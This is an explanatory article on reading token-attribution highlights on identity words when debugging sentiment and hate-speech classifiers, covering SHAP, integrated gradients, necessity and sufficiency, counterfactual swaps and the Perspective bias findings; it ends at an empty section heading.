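# Interpreting feature attributions that highlight gendered, identity-related or spurious words when debugging text classifiers

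## Token attributions and their use in debugging text classifiers

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each part of the input a score for its contribution to that prediction. In a text classifier, the parts are words or pieces of words, and most tools show the scores as colour behind the text, with stronger colour for higher scores. Developers use these displays in debugging because a model can do well on a test set while relying on words that should not determine the prediction. Much of this work concerns sentiment models, which classify reviews as positive or negative, and toxicity models, which help websites moderate comments. In both, the highlighted word is sometimes "women", "Muslim" or "gay", and the developer has to interpret the highlighting.

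### From text to probability

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to a class. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary the model holds an embedding, a list of numbers that training has adjusted. Its later layers combine the embeddings of a text into one number, the logit, which can take any value. When there are only two classes, the sigmoid function converts the logit $z$ into a probability:

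$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher logits give higher probabilities. Whoever runs the classifier then picks a threshold and treats comments that score above it as toxic.

A toy toxicity model shows the arithmetic. It reacts to two words only:

$$z = -2 + 1.5 \cdot \text{gay} + 2.5 \cdot \text{idiot}$$

Each word counts as 1 if the comment contains it and as 0 if not. A comment with neither "idiot" nor "gay" has a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.12. "You are an idiot" has a logit of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. "I am a gay man" has a logit of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38, about three times that of "I am a man", although it contains no insult.

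In this model, a word's weight shows its importance. A neural network has no single weight for each word, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. Attribution methods try to give each word a score for its importance in one particular text.

### Attribution scores and baselines

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the usual definition. The attribution of a prediction at an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, relative to a baseline $x'$, is a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$. For text, $a_i$ is the attribution score of token $i$. A highlight is a token that the tool shows the developer as having a high score.

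The baseline is an input that represents the absence of the features. Attributing an outcome to a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without that cause, and computing this comparison requires a concrete input for the second case. A black image works for pictures, but text has no equally obvious choice. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest all-zero embeddings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) also mentions the average embedding and the embeddings of placeholder tokens, such as the unknown-word token.

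The choice of baseline changes the scores even in very small models. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a model that multiplies two features, so the output is 1 only when both are 1. Two words that are offensive only in combination would behave roughly this way. The standard path method splits the credit equally if both features are 0 in the baseline, but gives all of it to the second feature if the first is already 1, because only the second has changed. Both results are correct for their baselines. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should state its assumptions.

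### Methods that remove words

The simplest method is occlusion. It deletes one token, or replaces it with a placeholder, and records the change in the output:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without token } i)$$

In the toy model, deleting "gay" from "I am a gay man" lowers the logit from −0.5 to −2, so the word's score is 1.5 in logits. The probability falls from 0.38 to 0.12, so its score is 0.26 in probability. Deleting "man" changes neither, so its score is 0.

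A word can have a large attribution on the logit scale and a small one on the probability scale. Suppose a richer model in which insults have already brought a comment to a logit of 4. Adding 1.5 for "gay" then moves the probability from 0.982 to 0.996, so the word scores only 0.014. Its weight is unchanged, but its highlight almost vanishes on the probability scale. A developer who looks only at probability scores in plainly abusive comments could therefore miss a word that seriously distorts predictions for polite ones.

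Occlusion also deletes only one token at a time, so it gives evidence about whether the prediction needs a word, but not about whether that word alone would be enough. In the multiplication example, deleting either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1. The scores add up to 2, even though deleting both features changes the output by only 1.

LIME, a method from 2016, looks at many deletions together. It works as follows:

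1. Make several hundred or several thousand copies of the text, each with a random subset of tokens masked or dropped.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the record of which tokens each copy kept, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Take the coefficient of each token as its attribution score.

The linear model approximates the classifier locally. It matches the toy model exactly on the logit scale, and with enough copies and no penalty on large coefficients, LIME returns 1.5 for "gay". For a neural network, the quality of the approximation depends on the number of copies and the masking method.

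SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ tokens in the text, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the tokens in the subset $S$ are present. The score of token $i$ is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

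The bracket is the change in output when token $i$ is added to the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the tokens. A Shapley value is thus the average change in output from adding a token, taken over all orderings. In the multiplication example, with the all-zero baseline, each feature gets one half, so the attributions correctly sum to the total change in output from the baseline.

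Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of words. "I am a gay man" has five words and 32 subsets, but a 25-word comment has more than 33 million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Above that, developers use approximations such as KernelSHAP, which samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. KernelSHAP weights the subsets so that the model's coefficients would equal the Shapley values if every subset were included.

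SHAP users must choose what to put in place of absent tokens. They can use reference values regardless of the remaining words, or average over text that could plausibly accompany those words. The two approaches give the same results only if features are independent, and words in a sentence are not. Deletion has a related weakness, because it can produce text unlike anything in the training data. Deleting "gay" from "I am a gay man" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "man" leaves "I am a gay", and part of the change in output may come from the odd wording.

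### Methods that use gradients

A neural network allows a cheaper approach. The gradient of the output with respect to an embedding measures how fast the output moves when each number in the embedding changes slightly. Since an embedding contains many numbers, the gradient for one token is itself a list, and a method has to reduce it to a single score. The gradient norm takes the length of the list:

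$$a_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2$$

Gradient times input multiplies the list by the embedding, number by number, and adds up the products:

$$a_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

The toy model, where the input for each word is 0 or 1, shows the difference. For "I am a gay man", the gradient of the logit with respect to "idiot" is 2.5, although the comment does not contain the word. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which is 0, gives "idiot" an attribution of 0. A gradient alone measures sensitivity, and a model can be very sensitive to an input that contributed nothing to the prediction.

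Gradients can also be too small. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so both formulas above give a score of 0, even though the input accounts for the whole output. This problem, called saturation, is common in well-trained classifiers, whose outputs level off at high confidence.

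Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in answer, collects the gradient at many points on the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In this formula, $i$ indexes the individual numbers in the embeddings. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, add up the results for all the numbers in a token's embedding to get the token's score. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. For the flat function, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be.

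Integrated gradients scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Gradient times input has this property only when the model is linear. The toy model is nonlinear on the probability scale, where gradient times input gives "gay" a score of 0.35. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it 0.26, the same score as deleting the word.

Nearly every attribution method returns 1.5 on the toy model's logit scale, but on a real network the methods often rank the words of the same sentence differently.

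### Signed and unsigned scores

Occlusion, LIME, SHAP, gradient times input and integrated gradients produce signed scores. In a toxicity model, a positive score means the token pushed the prediction towards "toxic", and a negative score means it pushed the other way. The gradient norm is unsigned, so it can be equally large for an insult and a "thank you".

For a sensitive token, meaning a word that marks gender, race, religion or another protected characteristic, the sign of the attribution matters as much as its size. A gradient-norm display that highlights "Muslim" in strong colour shows that the output is sensitive to the word, but not whether the word raises or lowers the toxicity score. Deleting the word and running the model again will usually show which. It also helps to check which class the tool is explaining, since a word that counts towards "toxic" counts against "non-toxic"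 by the same amount, and some tools change the colour accordingly.

### Highlights in debugging

Bastings and colleagues regard debugging as a strong use case for these methods. Their examples include sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, which largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a phrase such as "3 out of 10". A highlight on the rating would reveal this problem, but test accuracy does not, because the test reviews contain the same ratings.

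Bracamonte, Hidano and colleagues, in *Feature-level Approach for the Evaluation of Text Classification Models*, show the same thing with a gendered word. They trained an ordinary sentiment model on film reviews, without deliberately making it bad. Its accuracy was 88.9% overall and 94% on reviews that contained gender-related words. But when they ranked the words in those reviews by SHAP score, "women" was among the strongest negative features. When they then replaced "people" with "women" in a mild sentence about people in a film reacting to a crisis, the prediction changed from positive to negative. One sentence is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general, but through the ranking they found a word that the accuracy figures gave them no reason to suspect.

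Collecting scores over a whole dataset, as they did, was unusual. In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) searched the main archive of language-processing papers for work that used explanation methods to study social bias. They found only a handful of papers, all of which used feature attribution, and all but one applied it to just a few examples as illustrations.

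### The toxicity scores of 2017

The best-known case of sensitive words driving a text classifier's scores was found without an attribution method. In 2017, Google's Jigsaw unit launched Perspective, a free service that scored comments for toxicity. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, read a magazine article that used the service to rank American towns by how toxic their online commenters were, then tested it on descriptions of people. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" was among the phrases rated least toxic. Of the self-descriptions West tried, "I am a woman who is deaf" scored highest. MIT Technology Review got 72% for "Jews are human" and 79% for "Few Muslims are a terrorist threat".

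Jigsaw replied that the tool was a work in progress. According to *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017), a person familiar with the company explained more fully that comments containing such phrases were likely to contain swear words or other offensive language as well.

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw then measured this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), using 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early models trained on these comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The researchers counted how often identity words occurred in toxic comments and in the data as a whole. The last column below shows the first frequency divided by the second.

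| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

About 9.6% of the comments in a held-out sample of the same data were toxic. If that rate holds for the training comments, roughly 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). A model that raises its toxicity score when the word appears therefore fits its training labels better. Dixon and colleagues point out that their networks could take context into account. But the data contained too few harmless uses of the word for training to penalise a rule that ignored context.

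An experiment supports this account. The researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words and that they assumed to be harmless, so that the words were no longer disproportionately common in toxic text. They also matched the passages by length, since toxic comments tend to be short. They trained other models with 4,620 article passages chosen at random. They tested all the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am" or "I hate all" followed by an identity word, and measured how far each word's false-alarm rate was from the overall rate. The targeted passages cut the total of these gaps by 29%, whereas the random passages increased it by 5%. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. The imbalance in the data was evidently a cause of the problem, but it may not have been the only one, since most of the gap remained.

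Liu and Avci later trained a new classifier on the same Wikipedia comments. It gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Integrated gradients attributed most of the first score to the word "gay". Averaged over the test comments, the attribution score was 0.272 for "gay", 0.085 for "homosexual", 0.071 for "queer" and 0.012 for "lesbian", compared with about zero for the whole vocabulary. The four words rank in the same order by their share of toxic comments in the table. The highlight, the odd prediction and the word counts are all consistent here, which makes this a convenient teaching example, but it is less clear how typical it is.

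The problem persisted after the early models. In a later check, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* found that Perspective gave a sentence beginning "As a Black woman" a 32% probability of being toxic, and the same sentence beginning "As a French man" 3%. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, and cites findings that it flagged too much LGBTQIA+ content and African-American English and missed much of the hate aimed at marginalised groups. Outsiders could measure these disparities but not explain them, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the data or under what instructions. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, and its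 documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

A developer with access to the model and its training data can investigate further than Perspective's users could. Suppose an attribution tool strongly highlights "gay" in a comment that the classifier has called toxic. The model may be treating the word itself as offensive, perhaps because of how it was used in the training comments. The comment may be an attack on gay people, in which case the word identifies the target and a hate speech classifier has good reason to use it. Or the attribution method may have scored the wrong token, and the model may be reacting to something else in the sentence. Retraining would make sense in some of these cases and do harm in others, but the highlight looks the same in all of them, so the developer needs more evidence before deciding whether to retrain.

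## What it means for a word to be important

A developer who sees a strong highlight on "women" will usually conclude that the word is important to the prediction, which can mean several things. The prediction might change if the word were removed (necessity), or the word might keep the prediction the same even when the rest of the text changes (sufficiency). A developer who is worried about bias may instead want to know whether replacing the word with another group's word would change the prediction (a counterfactual swap).

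*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence "I hate women" to show that a word can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient for it. Hate speech needs a target group, and "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, so "women" should be necessary for a hateful prediction. It should not be sufficient, because mentioning women does not make a text hateful. A classifier that flagged every mention of women would also label this sentence correctly, and the highlight on "women" could look the same as it would for a classifier without this flaw.

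A word's attribution score does not establish whether the word is necessary or sufficient for the model's verdict. The toy toxicity model from the previous section starts at a logit of −2 and adds 1.5 for "gay" and 2.5 for "idiot", so "gay" has an attribution score of 1.5 logits. Suppose the model calls a sentence toxic when the probability is above 0.5. "You are a gay idiot" has a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so the model calls it toxic. Removing "gay" lowers the probability to 0.62, which is still toxic, so "gay" is not necessary for the verdict. Removing "idiot" instead lowers it to 0.38, which is not toxic, so "gay" is not sufficient either.

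If a moderator now lowers the threshold to 0.3, "I am a gay man", at 0.38, is classified as toxic. Deleting "gay" lowers the output to 0.12, and no change to the other words can bring it below 0.38 while "gay" remains. The word is now both necessary and sufficient for that label, but its attribution score is still 1.5.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

In a real classifier, whether a prediction changes depends on what replaces the word. Balkır and colleagues therefore define both properties as probabilities, using ideas from causal inference. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the text, $a$ the word at position $i$, and $y$ the prediction. The necessity of the word is

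$$N_{x_i,y} = P_{c \sim \mathcal{D}_n(x)}\bigl(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is a text similar to $x$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_n(x)$. The arrow means that the researcher replaces the word at position $i$ with a different word $a'$ and leaves the other words unchanged. Necessity is the share of similar texts that contain the original word and receive the same prediction as $x$ in which replacing the word produces the opposite prediction $y'$.

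Sufficiency runs the other way:

$$S_{x_i,y} = P_{c \sim \mathcal{D}_s(x)}\bigl(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\bigr)$$

To measure sufficiency, the researcher takes similar texts that lack the word and receive the opposite prediction, adds the word to each, and calculates the share whose prediction changes to $y$.

The two numbers can vary separately. For a classifier that correctly flags "I hate women", the scores of the word "women" would suggest the following:

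| Necessity | Sufficiency | Likely behaviour of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | It needs both a target group and hostile wording |
| High | High | It reacts to "women" almost regardless of the other words |
| Low | High | "Women" is enough, but so is the rest of the sentence |
| Low | Low | It relies on "hate" and largely ignores the target |

Terms vary across the field. Researchers who evaluate rationales, the passages meant to justify a prediction, often call necessity "comprehensiveness". They also use "sufficiency" for the change in a model's confidence when only the rationale remains, as *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) does. Under that definition, a smaller value is better.

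### Estimating the two scores

Checking every similar text is impossible, so Balkır and colleagues sample them:

1. Mask a random subset of the words. To measure the necessity of "women", the subset always includes "women". To measure its sufficiency, the subset always leaves "women" in place.
2. Have a language model fill each gap with a phrase of one to seven tokens.
3. Run the classifier on the new texts.
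4. For necessity, take the weighted share of texts whose prediction changed. For sufficiency, take the weighted share that kept the original prediction, relative to a baseline.

To divide the credit among the words, the necessity score gives each text a weight proportional to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of words the language model has replaced. Replacing "women" alone therefore counts twice as much as replacing "hate women". In the sufficiency score the weight is $1/(n-k)$, where $n$ is the length of the text, so a version that keeps only "women" counts twice as much as one that keeps "hate women". The method uses about 100 new texts per word for each score. As a shortcut, it does not check that each similar text had the prediction the formulas require before the change.

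The researchers trained the infilling model, a version of GPT-2, only on text that annotators had labelled neutral: 130,430 posts and comments from Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites. If they had included hateful comments, the model would often have generated hateful text around the word "women". A good classifier would have flagged the result, making "women" look sufficient for the prediction even though the infill had caused it. The model might well have followed "I hate" with another group, which would have kept the prediction hateful and made "women" look unnecessary. The neutral model instead produced sentences such as "I hate crying" and "I hate surprises".

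Filling the gaps avoids the broken sentences that deletion can leave. BERT, a language model that many classifiers build on, could also fill them, but it restores the original word about half the time, which makes predictable words seem unimportant. The infilling model's sentences, however, get worse when there are more gaps to fill.

The choice of replacement especially affects the necessity score. When Balkır and colleagues used mask symbols instead of generated phrases, the necessity of "Muslims" in one classifier fell from 0.65 to 0.36, while its sufficiency stayed at 0.82. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in large language models that rated how risky a prompt was. Replacing the risk factor that the models cited first with contrasting content gave a mean necessity of 0.71, while replacing it with another expression of the same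 kind of risk gave 0.31. A developer therefore needs to know what replaced a word to interpret its necessity score.

Sufficiency depends on which surrounding texts the researcher tries. For example, "great" makes a review positive unless "not" comes before it. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that no method can always find a fully sufficient part of the input if one example can appear inside another with a different label. Nine of the ten language, protein and molecular datasets they examined contained such pairs. Sufficiency below 1 is therefore normal, even for words that a model rightly treats as strong evidence.

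New contexts also introduce new difficulties. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to predict that it does when the two sentences share most of their words. They tested one model on two sets of pairs that shared many words but in which neither set's second sentences followed from the first. The model got 93.6% right on one set but only 56.2% on the other, which also required it to understand constructions such as the passive. Someone using only the harder set would have blamed the shared words for more of the errors than they caused.

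### A test on six classifiers

Balkır and colleagues tested their scores on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test cases that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote to find specific weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Most cases come from templates filled in with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The 29 tests include explicit hate ("I hate immigrants") and harmless sentences with similar wording ("I love immigrants"). Five trained annotators judged each case, and the final set keeps only those where at least four agreed with the intended label.

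The team trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets of social media posts. For each dataset, they trained one classifier to detect hate speech and another to detect abuse in general. They then calculated scores for "women" and "Muslims" in 120 explicitly hateful sentences, using only those that a classifier had flagged correctly. To see whether the scores revealed bias, they ran the same classifiers on 45 neutral and supportive sentences about each group.

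The table lists each classifier by its dataset's lead author and its training labels. The last column shows how many of the harmless sentences each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Word | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
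| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | Muslims | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | Muslims | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |
| Founta, hate | women | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, abuse | women | −0.07 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% |
| Davidson, hate | women | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | women | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% |
| Vidgen, hate | women | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% |
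| Vidgen, abuse | women | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% |

"Muslims" had almost the same SHAP score in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, but its sufficiency was 0.82 in the Founta classifier and 0.41 in the Davidson one. The Founta classifier also wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, compared with 22% for the Davidson classifier. A developer comparing only the highlights would have thought the two classifiers depended on the word about equally.

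SHAP was somewhat informative. Across the twelve rows, its rank correlation with the false alarm rate, the share of harmless sentences flagged, is 0.79, compared with 0.98 for sufficiency and 0.51 for necessity. LIME did worse. It gave "Muslims" an average score of −0.002 in the Davidson hate classifier, which flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims. Similar sufficiency scores can also go with very different false alarm rates. Sufficiency was 0.71 for "women" in one classifier and 0.74 for "Muslims" in another, but the false alarm rates were 36% and 78%.

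The very high correlation for sufficiency is not very surprising, because keeping "Muslims" and filling the rest of a sentence with neutral text produces something close to the harmless HateCheck sentences. The result confirms that the estimate measures what it should, but it comes from six classifiers, two groups and one training run per classifier, so it cannot show how well the method would work elsewhere.

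In the Founta hate classifier, "women" had a necessity of 0.99 and a sufficiency of 0.30 in the sentence "These women disgust me so much". "Disgust" had a necessity of 0.96, so the classifier's prediction depended on both words. When the sentence was about Muslims, the group's name scored 1 on both measures. The necessity of "disgust" dropped to 0.20, so the classifier would have flagged the sentence even without that word.

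Low necessity points to a different fault, which is flagging abuse that isn't aimed at people. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both groups' names, and it flagged 37% of the sentences that abused objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". It also flagged 72% of the abuse aimed at individuals, which is hardly an error for a classifier trained to detect abuse. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity for both names and flagged no abuse of objects or individuals.

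There is also a theoretical reason not to read either property from an ordinary attribution score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably show how a model would respond to a changed input. In the paper's experiments, which used tables and images rather than text, both methods performed close to random guessing.

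The distinction between necessity and sufficiency also applies to newer systems. Pawar and colleagues measured both in eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. They ranked the factors that each model cited as reasons for its risk rating, and the rankings by necessity and by sufficiency had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.87, depending on the model. The correlation was only 0.18 to 0.35 when the task was to match clients with financial advisers. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, extended sufficiency from words to whole concepts. They tested whether abuse classifiers relied too much on negative emotion, which is a useful sign of abuse but should not be enough by itself to classify a text as abusive.

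### Swapping one group's word for another's

A counterfactual swap is a necessity test with a narrower choice of replacements. In "I hate women", the prediction should change if "surprises" replaces "women", but not if "Muslims" does. A good hate speech classifier therefore shows high necessity for the group's name but little or no change in its prediction when another group's name replaces it.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the swap into a formal requirement, counterfactual token fairness. Let $\Phi(x)$ be all the versions of a text $x$ that result from exchanging one identity word for another on a fixed list. The classifier meets the requirement if

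$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

where $f$ is now the predicted probability and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference that the developer will accept. The average difference over all the swaps of a text is its counterfactual token fairness gap, one way of putting a number on individual unfairness. In their ordinary toxicity model, "Some people are gay" scored 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. The average gap was 0.14 on short, non-toxic comments from an internet forum.

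The requirement does not apply to swaps that change the true label. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a toxicity model should not have to score them equally. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Forcing equal scores on them can harm the more vulnerable group, because the model then has to ignore the word that makes the comment an attack.

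No rule was found that detects every asymmetric pair, in which swapping an identity word changes whether a comment is toxic. Non-toxic comments were therefore measured separately, because a harmless comment usually remains harmless after a swap. One exception is "black power", which can become "white power".

The toy model can now be extended with a weight $w$ for "straight":

$$z = -2 + 1.5 \cdot \text{gay} + w \cdot \text{straight} + 2.5 \cdot \text{idiot}$$

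Suppose $w$ is 0.3. "I am a straight man" then has a logit of −1.7 and a probability of 0.15, while "I am a gay man" has a logit of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38. The attribution score of "gay" is 1.5 logits, but "straight" would have scored 0.3 in its place. The 1.2-logit difference comes from how the model treats the two words, and nothing justifies it in a plain self-description.

Suppose instead that $w$ is 1.5. Both sentences now score 0.38, so the swap changes nothing. The attribution score of "gay" is still 1.5, so its highlight looks the same as before. The model treats the two words the same, but it penalises any mention of sexual orientation, since "I am a man" scores only 0.12. This can still be harmful even though the model passes the swap test. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues counted, "gay" was 25 times as common as "heterosexual", so an equal penalty would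 fall mostly on comments that mention gay people.

Garg and colleagues trained a model that behaves much like this second case. It replaced every listed identity word with the same placeholder, so it could not tell the groups apart. It scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, a gap of zero. Both scores were above the threshold of 0.5, so the model wrongly called both sentences toxic.

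Highlights and swaps can disagree in commercial systems too. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used both to test five moderation services in 2024. SHAP often gave high scores to identity words in harmless text that the services had flagged. The swaps agreed for "gay", which received hate scores 0.24 higher on average than the majority group's word. They disagreed for Google's text moderation service, which wrongly flagged a great deal of harmless text about Muslims, although swapping the word "Muslim" made less difference than the researchers expected. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false alarms. The service may also have reacted to religious words in general, as in the toy model with equal weights. SHAP also ranked "christians", "hindu" and "mormon" among the words that contributed most to the service's false alarms.

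Swaps can also reveal errors in the opposite direction. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) ran 421 HateCheck templates through four current language models, changing only the group. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but did not flag the same sentence about women.

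Differences in false alarms mostly shrank or disappeared once the sentences were identical. GLM-5.3-Flash had wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. More than half of those errors came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. A developer who examines highlights only in flagged comments would not find the hate against women that went unflagged.

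## When a sensitive word is a legitimate cue

A developer who sees "gay" or "women" highlighted may conclude at once that the classifier is biased. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The highlighted word names a group of people.
2. Membership of that group is irrelevant to the label.
3. A sound classifier gives irrelevant words no weight.

All three hold for "gay" in "I am a gay man" when the classifier detects toxic comments. In other texts or tasks, at least one fails, and the highlight may be harmless or even a sign that the model works.

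### Does the word name a group?

Attribution methods score tokens, and a token can have several meanings. "Black" may be a colour or part of the phrase "black comedy". *Her* is the title of a 2013 film, so a review can repeat the word without referring to any woman.

Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) ran into this ambiguity in *BTC-SAM* when they used language models to write test sentences for sentiment classifiers. They requested sentences about straight people, and one result described a cousin who "went straight to the court" to play basketball. Such misreadings occurred in only 0.77% of cases, but the researchers had told the model which kind of group they meant. In ordinary reviews and comments, other meanings of such words are probably much more common.

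Names are harder to interpret because they identify an individual as well as suggesting a gender or an ethnicity. *Beyond the Surface* (Wessel and Horych, 2024) describes a classifier that detects slanted wording in news. Given only the name "Donald Trump", it predicted "biased" with a confidence of 0.531, and given "Hillary Clinton" it predicted "not biased" with 0.809. The two differ in gender, but also in party and in how journalists write about them. A high score for "Spielberg" in a film review may mean that the model has learned that his films get good reviews. That is not gender bias, but it is still a fault, because this reviewer may have disliked the film.

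A word that names no group can still be a proxy for one. Kardkovács and colleagues used kippahs, turbans and kufis as signs of religion in the sentences they generated. A classifier could treat Jewish people differently because of the word "kippah" even if "Jewish" has an attribution score near zero.

### Does the group matter to the label?

Whether a sensitive word is a legitimate cue depends on the task. Hate speech must target a protected group, as "I hate women" showed, but abuse and negative sentiment need not. HateCheck, the test set that Balkır and colleagues used, contains 62 attacks on groups that are not protected under its definition, such as "Artists are parasites to our society". The correct label for these is "non-hateful". Replacing "artists" with "immigrants" is enough to make the sentence hateful.

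| Text | Hate speech? | Abuse? | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists are parasites to our society | No | Yes | Negative |
| Immigrants are parasites to our society | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| I live with two immigrants | No | No | Neutral |

A hate speech classifier has to use the word "immigrants" to get the first two rows right, but an abuse or sentiment classifier can get them right without it. A developer therefore needs the label's written definition before judging whether the highlighted word is a legitimate cue. A label such as "toxic" or "offensive" may be too imprecise to decide this.

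### Can a word matter only in combination?

Since a mention of Muslims is not hateful in itself, it is tempting to infer that a sound hate speech classifier should give "Muslims" no weight. A small calculation shows why this is wrong. Let $h$ be 1 if the text contains hostile wording and $g$ be 1 if it names a protected group. An ideal classifier for simple sentences is then

$$f = h \cdot g$$

This is the multiplication example again, so with an empty text as the baseline, "hate" and "Muslims" each get a Shapley value of one half in "I hate Muslims". In "I love Muslims", $h$ is 0, so the output stays at 0 whichever words are present, and "Muslims" scores 0. A crude classifier that flags every mention of the group, $f = g$, gives "Muslims" a score of 1 in both sentences. A highlight on "Muslims" is therefore expected in the hateful sentence, but in the friendly one it is a warning sign that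 the classifier may be flagging any mention of the group.

Even for irrelevant words, "no weight" is too strict a standard, because almost every word shifts a neural network's output slightly, so developers have to choose a tolerance. On a scale from 0 to 1, Kardkovács and colleagues treat a difference of more than 0.2 between the scores of two counterfactual versions of a sentence as significant, and cite an earlier proposal of 0.05.

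### Three senses of "spurious"

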